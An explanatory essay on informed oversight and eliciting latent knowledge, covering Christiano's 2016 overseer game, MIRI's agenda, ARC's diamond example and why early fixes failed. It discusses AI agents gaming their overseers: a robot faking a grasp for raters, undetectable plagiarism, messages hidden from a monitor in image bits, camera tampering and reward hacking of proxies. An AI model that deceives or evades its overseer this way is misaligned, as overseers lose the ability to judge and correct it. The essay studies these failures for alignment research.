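# Eliciting latent knowledge and the informed oversight problem

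## What problem do informed oversight and eliciting latent knowledge have in common?

Informed oversight and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) are two open problems in AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In both, a person has to judge the work of a machine that has information the person lacks. The researcher Paul Christiano wrote up informed oversight in 2016, and his organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed ELK in December 2021.

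A homeowner who hires a tiler to redo a bathroom faces an everyday version of the problem. The homeowner can see whether the lines are straight and the grout is clean, and pays and recommends the tiler on that basis. Only the tiler knows whether there is a waterproof membrane behind the tiles. If a whole town hires this way for years, tilers who skip the membrane will finish sooner, charge less and get more of the work, even if none of them sets out to cheat. The homeowner could ask about the membrane, but checking the answer would be no easier than checking behind the tiles.

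### Training by reward

The machines in question are neural networks: very large formulas whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training begins with a loss, a number that is high when the network's output is bad by some chosen measure and low when it is good. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. If θ stands for all the parameters and L(θ) for the loss, one step is

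θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the resulting skills into the network by hand, and nobody gets a list of them afterwards either.

Many tasks have no answer key from which to compute a loss, so designers usually train the system with a reward instead. The system, or agent, acts, an overseer (a person or a program) scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can be a poor measure of what the designers wanted. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes a learner that earns reward for its score in a video game. If it finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore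 the parts of the game the programmers cared about. More capable learners are better at finding glitches, which makes the problem worse.

Human ratings are one remedy, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which Christiano co-wrote. The agent starts by acting at random. Every so often, a person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The system then looks for the reward function that best explains those choices and trains the agent on it. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in code.

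The same release describes a small failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators were rating what the camera showed them. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The fix was sensible, but it required someone to notice the problem first.

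How often somebody will notice depends on the task. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can score a robot's driving. For economic policy or the security of a large computer network, one person cannot take in enough of the situation to judge what the agent did, and waiting for the results would delay feedback by years. In practice people use a measurable proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are. An agent that optimizes hard for that proxy may end up keeping up false appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings.

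### Approval, amplification and debate

Informed oversight came out of Christiano's proposal to make AI safe by building approval-directed agents, which are trained to do what a human would rate highly, given time to think about it. An approval-directed agent picks the action it predicts the overseer would approve of, whereas a goal-directed agent picks whatever action it predicts will bring about some outcome, even by means its designers never considered. An overseer who forgot to forbid something drastic can still withhold approval when it comes up. As an early example, Taylor and colleagues cite TAMER, a 2009 framework by Knox and Stone in which a learner pursues short-term human approval.

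A guest on the podcast AXRP (2025) described a more recent training method based on this idea. It judges each action by whether the overseer approves of it now, and later reward does not count in the action's favour. If an agent could spend several steps tampering with its own reward to get high scores from then on, those steps would earn no credit for the later scores, and an overseer who could not see their purpose would have no particular reason to rate them well. The method therefore protects against this kind of cheating, but it does much less about an action that looks good on its own and has a flaw the overseer cannot see.

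In informed oversight, an overseer's approval is useful only if the overseer understands the agent's action. According to *Informed oversight*, an entry on Arbital, a site for explaining technical ideas, it can be difficult to oversee an agent through reward even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. Taylor and colleagues, following Christiano, explain that this is because some bad actions, such as plagiarism, are easier to commit than to detect.

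Even if a smart overseer is not enough alone, it might be with help from AI. Two proposals for providing this help recur throughout work on both problems.

The first is amplification. A human splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current AI answer them, and the human combines the answers. The AI then trains to reproduce the combined answer, and the cycle repeats with a slightly better AI. Christiano and colleagues found that this could teach a network five toy algorithmic tasks almost as quickly as training on the true answers. However, a hand-coded program took the human's place, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split up messy real questions.

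*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, in which two AIs argue for their answers in short turns and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If one recommends Bali for a holiday, the other can point out that the human's passport will not arrive in time, and the first can reply that an expedited service exists. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues say is an empirical matter in any given setting.

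*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) provides some evidence in debate's favour. Its judges could not read the short story under discussion, but somebody in such an experiment has the story and can check the judges' answers. In the cases that matter for informed oversight and ELK, nobody can make that check.

### What the agent may know

Taylor and colleagues say that a system "has beliefs" about a complex domain if it can make predictions or answer questions about it, so a neural network can have beliefs in this modest sense. Christiano's abstract for a talk, which Gerlach posted under the title *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gives an example. A network trained to predict the next frame of a video may work out the positions and velocities of the objects in it, because that helps with the prediction. The network isn't trained to report the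 velocities, and they don't appear in its output. They are latent knowledge in the sense of ELK, which means information that the network computes and uses but that an observer of its output may never see.

The argument is stronger when a camera is unreliable. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. If the AI correctly predicts a reassuring picture because somebody is going to tamper with the camera, its calculation must include the tampering somewhere, but the people watching see only the picture.

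To reason about such cases on paper, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the AI and the human store what they know in a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, together with the probability of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. Take the bathroom again, with an arrow from "leak behind the tiles" to "stain on the ceiling below". Suppose leaks occur in 5% of bathrooms, a leak produces a stain 80% of the time, and a stain appears anyway in 10% of bathrooms without a leak. Someone who sees a stain can then work backwards:

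0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

The stain raises the probability of a leak from 5% to about 30%. Working backwards like this from an observation to its probable cause is called inference. It takes one line of calculation with two variables, but can be prohibitively slow with a great many. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, real networks are unlikely to be this tidy inside. They use Bayes nets because a training method that fails even in the tidy case does not work in every case.

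*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page by the research group EleutherAI, describes some variation on asking the model what it thinks as the most common approach. This is sometimes reasonable, but training shapes the model's answers in the same way as its other outputs. Somebody scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. An overseer who cannot tell whether the camera shows what is really there also cannot tell whether the model's answer about it is honest.

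In both problems, training rewards what the overseer can see, and the agent may know more than that. If good work and work that merely looks good earn the same score, the score does not steer gradient descent towards the good work. If the second kind is easier to produce, or looks slightly better, training will tend to favour it. The resulting errors are worse than random grading mistakes, which go in both directions, so that many of them cancel out across enough examiners. Errors that survive training are the ones the overseer missed, so they collect where the overseer is weakest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) likewise predicts that optimisation will concentrate the mistakes of AI agents doing safety research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

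One way to choose between two networks with equal scores is to add a regularizer, a penalty R(θ) that depends on some feature of the network besides its score, such as how complicated it is or how much computation it uses. Training then minimises L(θ) + λR(θ), where λ sets the weight of the penalty, so it favours the network with the smaller penalty when the losses are equal. Much of the work on ELK is a search for a penalty that is reliably smaller for an honest network than for a misleading one.

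### Who posed the two problems

Christiano, then a doctoral student, described informed oversight in a blog post in March 2016. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists him at the University of California, Berkeley that September, with a recommended $50,000 for his project "Counterfactual Human Oversight". On 4 May, MIRI (2016) announced a forthcoming research programme on machine learning, listed informed oversight second among eight problems, and thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano for "seeding many of the initial ideas". The full agenda, by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, followed in July. That month, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) summed up informed oversight as training a system to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer assess it accurately.

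Christiano first wrote up the informed oversight problem and later led the work on ELK. In MIRI's agenda, Taylor and colleagues cite his write-up for both the central observation, that a cleverer overseer is not enough, and the remedy they suggest exploring, which is to have the agent produce a report alongside its action. The agenda brought the problem to a wider audience and included it alongside seven others.

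In between, Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017 and went to OpenAI. He eventually ran the language model alignment team there (Filan, 2021). By December 2021 he had moved to ARC, and he published the ELK report that month with Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy.

The ELK report hardly mentions informed oversight, although Christiano had worked on that problem earlier. It appears in a footnote, in a list of his earlier writings on the obstacles to debate and amplification. An appendix on related problem statements omits it but includes "generalizable environmental goals", which comes right after informed oversight in MIRI's list of eight. Christiano and colleagues instead trace ELK to ontology identification, the problem of finding which parts of an AI's model of the world correspond to the things humans talk about, which they credit to researchers at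 MIRI. When ARC announced the report, it described the main contribution as a set of possible approaches and "a more precise discussion" of why the problem seems difficult and important. It compared this with ontology identification and "other similar statements", without naming informed oversight.

The shared author and the shared difficulty therefore don't settle whether these are the same problem, so that a solution to one would also solve the other. They also don't settle whether ARC made Christiano's 2016 problem more precise or mostly gave it a new name.

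## What did the 2016 informed oversight problem ask for?

Christiano's 2016 post described the problem as a game between two agents, A and an overseer B. A receives a task x and produces an output y = A(x). B looks at both and returns a score B(x, y) between 0 and 1, and training adjusts A to raise its scores. B cares about U(x, y), the value of output y on task x by B's own goals, but cannot observe it directly, so the score is an estimate of it. If x is a request for an essay on *Hamlet*, then y is the essay, B(x, y) is its grade, and U(x, y) is what the essay is worth to B, which depends partly on whether A wrote it or copied it.

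Without changes, this game produces an agent that gets high marks, and Christiano wanted to modify it so that the agent writes the best essays it can. Saunders repeats this requirement in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, where A should end up maximising U(x, A(x)) "to the best of A's ability". Oversight has therefore not failed if a weak agent writes a dull essay, provided it could not have written a better one. Saunders raises the possibility that such an agent might even write something that closely resembles a book it has never come across, which would not be a failure either. The failure Christiano had in mind is an agent that knows something bad about its own output and still gets the reward.

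### A generous set of assumptions

The post assumes that the overseer, B, is aligned, stronger than A and better informed about the world. Because B is aligned, nobody has to worry about whether U is the right thing to want. These conditions are easier than the ones people usually worry about with advanced AI. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a 2016 talk, begins with a system much smarter than a human, which manipulates or coerces the human into giving a bad story a high score. Christiano's assumptions mostly set that danger aside, because A is weaker than B. The talk also describes less intelligent systems that plagiarise or hide messages in their work, and those remain a problem even for a stronger overseer.

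Nearly everything about the procedure may change. A can produce other outputs besides y, B can look at how A arrived at y, and the score can depend on all of it. But the talk says of MIRI's whole agenda that building a safe system should not be exponentially slower than building a generic one. Taylor and colleagues say, also of their whole agenda, that a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system never discovering some discoverable fact or never coming up with a particular strategy. For example, a solution should not depend on A never thinking of copying.

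### Why a stronger overseer seems to be enough

If a share's market price already reflects everything an amateur investor knows, the investor has no reason to expect the price to be too high rather than too low, or the reverse. Arbital calls this kind of estimate "efficient". B's score is an efficient estimate of U relative to A if A cannot predict whether the score will be too high or too low. Maximising the score and maximising U are then the same from A's point of view.

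A little probability shows why. Let I_A stand for everything A knows when it chooses y, and I_B for everything B knows when it scores y. Write E[U | I] for the value of U that someone who knows I should expect on average. B's best estimate is then B(x, y) = E[U(x, y) | I_B]. If I_B includes all of I_A,

E[B(x, y) | I_A] = E[ E[U(x, y) | I_B] | I_A ] = E[U(x, y) | I_A]

The second step is a standard rule that one's best guess about a better-informed person's estimate is one's own best guess about the quantity being estimated. So the output that A expects to score highest is also the one it expects to be best. B can misjudge an essay badly, as long as A could not have predicted the mistake.

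The argument fails if I_A contains anything that I_B lacks, which can happen even if B is cleverer than A. A learns things about y while computing it, which Christiano called "logical facts". These facts follow from what everybody already knows, but finding them takes computation. For example, someone who multiplies 89 by 97 to get 8,633 knows its factors, while someone who knows the same arithmetic but sees only 8,633 has to try out divisors. B may be far better at arithmetic than A and still lack such a fact because it hasn't done the same calculation.

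Even an overseer whose marks are right on average can end up rewarding the wrong thing. Suppose a polished original essay is worth 0.9 to B, a polished copy 0.1 and a plain original 0.6. B can tell polished from plain but not original from copied. If a quarter of polished essays are copies, B's best estimate for any polished essay is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

An agent whose own writing is plain gets 0.60 for honest work and 0.70 for copying, so training teaches it to copy. As copying spreads, B may notice and lower its marks for polished essays. Once three quarters of polished essays are copies, B's estimate for a polished essay drops to 0.30, half the mark for a plain original. This removes the incentive to copy, but also the incentive to write a polished original. The mark for a polished essay would have to be above 0.60 to encourage polished originals over plain ones, and below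 0.60 to discourage copying. B cannot tell the polished originals from the copies, so it has to give both the same mark.

### What the agent could prove

Arbital illustrates the problem with a partly solved Sudoku. A has to fill in some of the empty cells, and U is high if those cells belong to some complete solution. The puzzle must have many solutions, because if it had only one, as a newspaper Sudoku does, B could solve it and compare. A works out a full solution and hands over part of it. B can solve the puzzle too, but will probably arrive at a different solution, so B can't use it to check A's. A lazier agent could enter digits that break no rule so far but make the puzzle impossible to finish, and B would have trouble telling that agent's answer from A's.

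Here A can settle the matter by giving B the rest of the grid. B checks that each row, column and box contains every digit once, which takes 27 checks on a standard grid.

Arbital's next case uses a one-way function, O, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. One example is SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random. Suppose U is high for strings of the form O(111w), meaning the outputs of O on inputs that begin with 111. A picks some w, computes O(111w) and hands over the result. B sees 256 random-looking bits and has no practical way to find out which input produced them. But if A also hands over w, B can compute O(111w) and check that it matches.

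A comment on Arbital's entry observes that the agent can justify its answer in both of these cases, and that it is easy to give it a reason to do so. B can announce that outputs without a proof will get no reward. Honest agents will then supply the proof, which dishonest agents won't have.

Plagiarism is harder. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that writes novels and copies one using a simple rewriting scheme, which defeats a text search but would be obvious to a person comparing the two books. In the version Saunders uses, A writes a critical analysis with a library as its source material, and B has time to look at only a small fraction of the books. If the library holds a million books, A needs to open only one to copy from it, but B would have to check them all to rule out copying. If A names the book it copied, B can confirm the plagiarism in minutes, so there is a short proof that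 the work is bad. An honest author can't offer a similarly short proof of originality, because it would have to show that the text matches none of the million books.

The same problem arises with hidden messages, which Taylor and colleagues call a somewhat less plausible example but one that makes the difficulty particularly clear. A has to draw pictures of cats, and B has to make sure that A is not using them to send messages to a third party, C. A digital picture stores the brightness of each point as a number, and changing 200 to 201 makes no visible difference, so the last bit of each number can carry other data. A black-and-white picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points has a million such bits, enough for a text of about 125,000 characters. In a picture with no hidden message, these bits would be uniformly random. If A encrypts its message with C's public key (a published code that lets anyone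 lock a message so that only C can unlock it), the encrypted bits look just as random. However clever B is, it has no effective way to tell the two kinds of picture apart without C's private key.

B therefore has to give both pictures the same score, which, according to Arbital, either fails to reward A for clean pictures or rewards it for pictures with messages in them. A could prove that a picture contains a message by revealing the message and how it encrypted it, since B could then repeat the encryption and get the same bits, but A usually cannot prove that a picture contains no message. Arbital mentions that B could reward A for generating its output in a provably random way, but this helps only where B wants randomness.

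Arbital has a second one-way function example with the same structure, in which U is high for strings that are *not* equal to O(111w) for any short w. A dishonest agent could show that its string is bad by revealing w. An honest agent that picked its string at random can only show that the string is good by having B try every short w.

The commenter on Arbital's entry sorts the cases along these lines. The Sudoku and the first one-way function allow a short proof that the output is good. With hidden messages and the second one-way function, it is only possible to prove that the output is bad. Plagiarism belongs in this second group. The commenter adds that realistic settings will have plenty of arguments on both sides, and asks how one might elicit the negative ones. That seems to me the right question for only some of the cases, but those are where the incentive problem arises, because the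 only party that has the proof would lose reward by showing it.

### A toy model with an oracle

Christiano's post also has a toy model that measures all effort in queries to an oracle, a black box O that takes in a string of bits and returns another. The only way to learn O's answer for a given string is to query it. A can cheat by outputting O(zxx), where z is any string A chooses and xx is the task string written twice. Calculating with this model requires some further details, and the following choices are one way to fill them in.

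Let x be 20 bits long, z 160 bits and y 200 bits, so that zxx also has 200 bits. An output y passes B's test if O(y) begins with x, which B can check with one query. The oracle's answers are random except for a built-in shortcut, which makes every string of the form O(zxx) pass the test for x. Outputs from the shortcut are worth nothing to B, and any other output that passes is worth 1.

An honest agent tries strings until one passes. Each has a 1 in 2^20 chance, so the search takes about 2^20 queries, or roughly a million. A cheating agent can always pass with one query by picking any z, asking for O(zxx) and returning the answer.

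B now has a string that passes the test and must determine whether it came from the shortcut. Without help, B has to check whether any possible value of z produces y. There are 2^160 values, about 1.5 × 10^48, so trying them all at a billion billion queries a second would take more than 10^22 years. Even an overseer with a million times A's budget could make only 2^40 queries, which covers one value in every 2^120. The gap grows with longer tasks, because in this version an honest search takes 2^n queries for a task of n bits, while a full check takes 2^(8n).

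B could tell whether A cheated from a log of A's queries. The honest agent's log has about a million lines, each a string that A tried, with y at the end. The cheating agent's log contains a query that ends in x written twice. B can find such a line with an ordinary text search, then send that query to the oracle and check whether it returns y. Instead of making 2^160 queries, B reads about as many lines as A made queries.

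An honest search can also produce a shortcut output by accident. Of the roughly 2^180 strings that pass, at most 2^160 come from the shortcut, so this happens at most about once in a million searches. A would not know it had happened, and would still have done as well as it could according to U.

The log works because the queries fully describe how A found y, and B can read them. Saving every number a neural network computes also gives a complete record, but the numbers aren't labelled. If the network memorised a passage during training, there may be no step where it visibly looks the passage up. Arbital considers letting B see A's thought processes, but objects that B would then have to understand something about A's mental architecture. It prefers a solution that makes only weak assumptions about how A works inside.

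### MIRI's version

Taylor and colleagues discussed informed oversight in about three pages of their July 2016 agenda. They treated the examples as cases of a general pattern, in which a system's behaviour can differ from the intended behaviour in many ways that are hard to detect, and at least some of those differences are bad. They wanted a general strategy against all of them, since a plagiarism detector doesn't catch hidden messages.

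Taylor and colleagues' main suggestion is to have A add Christiano's report, r, which for a story could list the works that the story refers to or copies from. The report should be as informative as possible, even if the action then scores lower. They leave open what kind of thing r should be. A list of books exposes plagiarism but wouldn't reveal a message hidden in the last bits of a picture. If the system can also misbehave in a way that nobody has thought of, nobody can design a report format to reveal it. They propose to study which space of reports would be wide enough, and how to train a system to produce both an action that scores well given the report and a report that is informative given the action. Whether training an agent to explain itself can work at all is a separate question. According to a footnote to MIRI's talk, someone in the audience asked whether the report wouldn't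 be subject to the same concerns as the story.

Taylor and colleagues also distinguish informed oversight from scalable oversight, a problem that Dario Amodei and co-authors had posed the same year. Scalable oversight is about supervising a system when human feedback is expensive, while informed oversight is about supervising complex and potentially deceptive systems, even if feedback is cheap. B could look at the cat picture a million times and learn nothing more. The distinction isn't sharp, because an overseer that could make 2^160 queries would have no trouble with the toy model. In practice, the difference is that a larger budget for human ratings helps with scalable oversight but barely helps with the cases above.

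Most of the remaining discussion covers research on making machine learning systems more transparent. Some methods treat the system as a black box and estimate which features of the input mattered for one decision. Others build models simple enough to read in full, such as short lists of rules for medical predictions. Taylor and colleagues think it is unclear whether the black-box methods will scale to highly capable systems. They say that none of the work to date deals with a system that may be able to manipulate its supervisors, and that much work remains before anyone even knows what sort of formal or statistical guarantee to ask for.

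Part of the reason may be that their version has no U, no account of how A comes to know more than a smarter B, and no toy model for testing proposals. It calls for actions that are good and that overseers can accurately assess, but doesn't specify how to trade one off against the other. An agent could make itself very easy to assess by sticking to dull work. In Christiano's formulation, that would count as a failure if the agent could have done better, because the standard is U and the report is only a means to it. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano lists research he was interested in funding, and his short version of the problem there is closer to MIRI's. He asks for a way to train an AI that both acts and tells its overseer what the overseer needs to know to judge it.

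### How much of alignment the problem contains

In 2016 Christiano thought that informed oversight might contain all the difficulty of alignment, even though the problem assumes an aligned overseer who is stronger than the agent. Those assumptions match his plan for building AI systems through amplification, in which a human assisted by copies of the current AI trains the next one. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, the new agent is stronger than any one assistant but much weaker than the whole team.

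The overseer is therefore stronger than the agent it trains in every round. If the team is aligned, and if a solution to informed oversight lets an aligned overseer train an agent that does its best to achieve the overseer's goals, the new agent will also be aligned and the next round can begin. Repeating this, starting from a human, could in principle produce aligned systems far more capable than humans. But if an overseer with all these advantages cannot safely train a weaker agent, there is little reason to expect an overseer with fewer advantages to do better.

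Informed oversight does not cover the step from aligned assistants to an aligned team, and that step is the weak point. In the FAQ's example, a team's operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants sets the subgoal of increasing views, and another pursues it without knowing its purpose and ends up counting every view three times, though no assistant meant any harm. The FAQ lists how to keep alignment intact through amplification as an open question, and it separately calls for techniques to stop agents from going wrong on unusual inputs.

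Christiano later added a note to his post saying that informed oversight no longer seemed the most serious problem. It remained a problem, though. The FAQ calls producing comprehensible descriptions of arbitrary cognition a major open problem, both in his agenda and in AI safety generally, and says he was then focusing on it more than on any other part of the agenda.

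## Why did the early solutions to informed oversight fail?

Most of the early proposals tried to give B the information A has about its own output. Christiano's 2016 post considered four ways of doing this, and William Saunders later proposed others. The case against them rests almost entirely on hypothetical situations in which the training would reward the wrong behaviour.

### Models that people can read

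One option is to build A only from models a person can read, such as short lists of rules. A still trains on B's score, but B can read the rules before scoring. If a rule copies passages out of a book, B will see it.

Nobody knows how to write a good essay on *Hamlet* with a short list of rules. The models that do well on hard tasks are large neural networks, so a developer who uses only short lists of rules gives up most of the performance. A longer list doesn't help much, because B would have to work out what ten million rules do together, even if each rule is clear by itself.

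### A second model that explains the first

Another option is to leave A as it is and train a second model, C, to explain it. (This C is not the recipient of the hidden messages.) C studies A's computation and output, writes an explanation for B, and is rewarded for how informative the explanation is to B. Because C isn't rewarded for a good essay, it has no incentive to hide what A did wrong.

C's task is hard because it has to discover what A already knows. A may have copied a passage in one step, and C has to find that step among many unlabelled numbers. If C fails, B gets no warning and so may conclude that the essay is original.

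Researchers have since measured how much better a model explains itself than an outsider does, an advantage they call privileged access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to describe their own internal workings did so better than other models fine-tuned to describe them, even when the others were more capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers also help other models predict its behaviour better than an outsider's explanations do.

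Other experiments found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cites an experiment on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models guessed their own temperature no better than they guessed other models'.

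The 2025 result seems the most relevant to C because it concerns internal computations. An outsider can learn how a model tends to behave from enough examples, but C has to report what A did on one occasion. If insiders are better at this, C starts at a disadvantage that making it larger may not remove.

Specialised training might reduce the disadvantage. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* describes an explainer, built from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, that did better than GPT-4, which was probably about ten times larger. Its developers used an automatic scorer to rate how well descriptions matched reality, then trained the explainer on the high-scoring ones. A reader asked whether an explainer trained this way would learn to write descriptions that score well rather than accurate ones. That would recreate the informed oversight problem, with C in A's place.

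### Paying the agent for information

Since A is well placed to know what it did, Christiano also considered having A write the explanation itself. A produces an output and a report, and training maximises

B + λ·Info

where B is the overseer's score after reading the report, Info measures how much the report told the overseer, and λ sets how much that information is worth. The scores in this table are illustrative.

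| What A does | B | Info | Total if λ = 0.5 | Total if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original essay | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copies and conceals it | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Copies and discloses it | 0.20 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.20 |

A gets 0.95 for concealed copying whatever λ is, and 0.20 + λ for disclosed copying. Its best option is therefore to copy and conceal it when λ is below 0.75, and to copy and disclose it when λ is higher, so original work is never the best option.

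No other choice of λ would fix this, because Info is zero for both original work and concealed copying. Suppose concealed copying looked slightly worse and scored 0.85. Original work would then score highest at low values of λ, but it would also do so with no reward for information. The reward therefore can't help in this example, and any λ above 0.70 would do harm by making disclosed copying score highest.

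The early solutions failed because B cannot distinguish an output that needs no explanation from one whose explanation A has withheld. B receives an essay and an empty report both from an honest author, who has nothing to confess, and from a plagiarist who doesn't confess, so B has to give them the same score. Penalizing A for empty reports would hurt the honest author as much as the plagiarist, and would make it more attractive to copy something and admit it.

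Rewarding self-criticism is more promising when somebody can check the work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs. The model learned to identify problems in its own reasoning and had an incentive to fix them before finalising a proof. Its developers also trained a verifier to judge the proofs, and added a check on the verifier because it sometimes reported problems that weren't there. Unlike a plagiarist whose source B will never open, a model that hides a gap in a proof risks being caught by the verifier.

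*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* tried to solve the problem without explanations. If B gives high scores to many different outputs, A may settle on a bad one, so the proposal rewards A for variety as well as for its score. This could work in the toy model with the oracle if anyone could measure variety properly. Very few of the strings that pass B's test are shortcut outputs, so an agent that spread its outputs evenly over all the passing strings would hardly ever cheat.

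One way to measure variety is to train another model to estimate how likely A is to produce each output. But according to one reply to the proposal, that model can't tell good outputs from bad ones either. If A uses the shortcut with a random z each time, its outputs look like random strings and seem as varied as honest ones. According to another reply, bad outputs may also outnumber good ones, because a good plan has to get every step right, while a plan with one subtle mistake can vary freely in its other steps.

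### Separate training for the action and the explanation

Christiano's remaining idea was to stop the two rewards from interfering with each other. A single network produces both the action and the explanation, but B's score trains only how it chooses the action, and Info trains only how it writes the explanation. The essay's grade then doesn't affect the explaining part's reward, much like the reporter in ELK, and the part that chooses the action earns nothing extra for producing an essay with a lot to disclose. In the example above, if the explaining part reveals every copied passage, copying earns 0.20 and original work earns 0.90, so A writes original work.

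This works only if the explaining part can describe whatever A learns to do. Suppose it recognises word-for-word copying but misses copies in which A rewords every sentence. Reworded copies still score 0.95, so training pushes A towards whatever the explaining part can't yet describe. Training on B's score may also change parts of the network that both tasks share, and the score doesn't reward keeping those parts easy to explain. The explaining part is closer to A's information than C would be, but it can fail in the same way.

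### Rare checks with large penalties

Saunders's proposal, improbable oversight, used punishment instead. B checks each output against randomly chosen advice, which in the plagiarism case is a random selection of library books. If B finds copying, A gets a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that punishment must increase "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty".

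Suppose A gains 1 by copying from a book, and B has time to read 1,000 of the library's million books. B then has a 0.001 chance of opening the right one, so the penalty has to be more than 1,000. If it is 2,000, the average result of copying is

1 − 0.001 × 2,000 = −1

Copying is no longer worthwhile, even though 999 in every 1,000 copied essays go undetected. The same method works in principle in the toy model. B guesses one value of z and uses a single query to check whether the shortcut would have produced A's output. Because z has 2^160 possible values, the penalty has to be about 1.5 × 10^48 times the gain.

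Saunders assumes that the pool of advice always contains something that would expose the misbehaviour, and that A understands how the penalties work. The library satisfies the first assumption if A copies only from books in it. The second is harder to satisfy, because A learns from the scores it actually receives. If an agent copies 100 times, with a 0.001 chance of detection each time, it has about a 90% chance of never being penalised, in which case training has rewarded it for copying 100 times.

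A comment on Saunders's post gives a formula for how much experience A needs. To estimate the average reward for an action to within ε, A needs roughly

Var(R | a) / ε²

examples, where Var(R | a) is the variance of the reward R for action a, a measure of how widely it varies. In the example the variance is about 4,000, so A would have to copy about 4,000 essays to learn the average to within 1. If the chance of detection falls to one in a billion and the penalty grows to match, A needs about 4 billion examples. In the toy model it needs about 6 × 10^48. Below one in a billion, the commenter expects that successful checks would never turn up in training, so the agent would come out exactly as if there were no penalties.

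A reply in the same thread argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent could work out the average without being caught, much as a driver can decide to pay for parking without having had a fine. That may be true of an agent that already cares about the penalty, but the commenter answers that an agent trained by reward comes to care about things only through its training, so the penalties have to appear there. The thread also considers showing A prepared examples of plagiarism with the penalties attached, but this might teach A to avoid only the kinds of copying in the examples, and not methods nobody has thought of.

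Large penalties can also distort the behaviour of an agent that understands them perfectly. Saunders imagines an agent, A, that can write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post and worries that its essay will accidentally resemble a book it hasn't read. Say 20 books in the library are close enough to its Shakespeare essay to count as plagiarism. B has about a 2% chance of opening one of them, so A expects to lose about 40 points and chooses the blog post, even if the Shakespeare essay would be far more valuable. For the same reason, A would favour actions whose faults, if they have any, are hard to detect.

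Saunders's fix is to scale each penalty by the actual chance of detecting that offence, so that hiding an offence better no longer helps. Saunders calls it unrealistic to expect B to know this chance, and a cautious estimate would remove only part of the distortion. Someone in the thread also notes that if A expects B to mistake its original book for a hard-to-detect copy, A may do best to plagiarise as obviously as possible, since obvious offences carry smaller penalties. Another participant replies that A would prefer to do nothing, which is at least a safe way to fail.

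Another suggestion in the thread was to let B see which books A opened, but then B could read those books and wouldn't need the huge penalties. Participants discussed trying the method in a toy model, but nobody reported a result.

### Rewarding each explanation once

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (May 2017), Saunders proposed that B score each action before reading its explanation instead of after. B would remember all earlier explanations and reward an explanation only for new information. In the example above with λ = 0.5, the first time A copies and explains how, it earns 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45. The next time, B recognises the trick, so copying earns 0.20 and the explanation earns nothing. Original work, at 0.90, is then the better choice. A also has no reason to save a trick for later, because each essay is a separate episode and A tries to do well only in the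 current one.

Giving A a bonus for explaining how it cheated works only if the explanations also apply to other cases. If A says only which book it copied, B learns about that one book, and A can collect the bonus again for each of the other 999,999. B needs to learn something more general, such as how A rewords passages or what copying looks like in a record of A's computation. This sometimes helps even when B can't detect the cheating. For example, once B knows that A hides messages in the last bits of cat pictures, B still can't read the messages but can randomise those bits in every picture, which removes one place to hide them.

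Saunders acknowledges that rewarding each kind of explanation only once makes explaining much harder to learn. An agent may also learn to deceive B some time before it learns to explain the deception well, and until then nobody could tell that it was misaligned. If A can't explain a deceptive strategy in general terms, the method doesn't help. Saunders asked for feedback on the idea but reported no experiment.

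### An experiment with a hidden variable

Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes a test that researchers could run. The agent removes all trace of a sensitive variable from some data, such as patients' sex from a set of medical records, while changing the data as little as possible. The overseer sees the altered records, along with the variable's true value for half of them, and tries to predict it for the rest. The agent gets a higher reward when the overseer fails.

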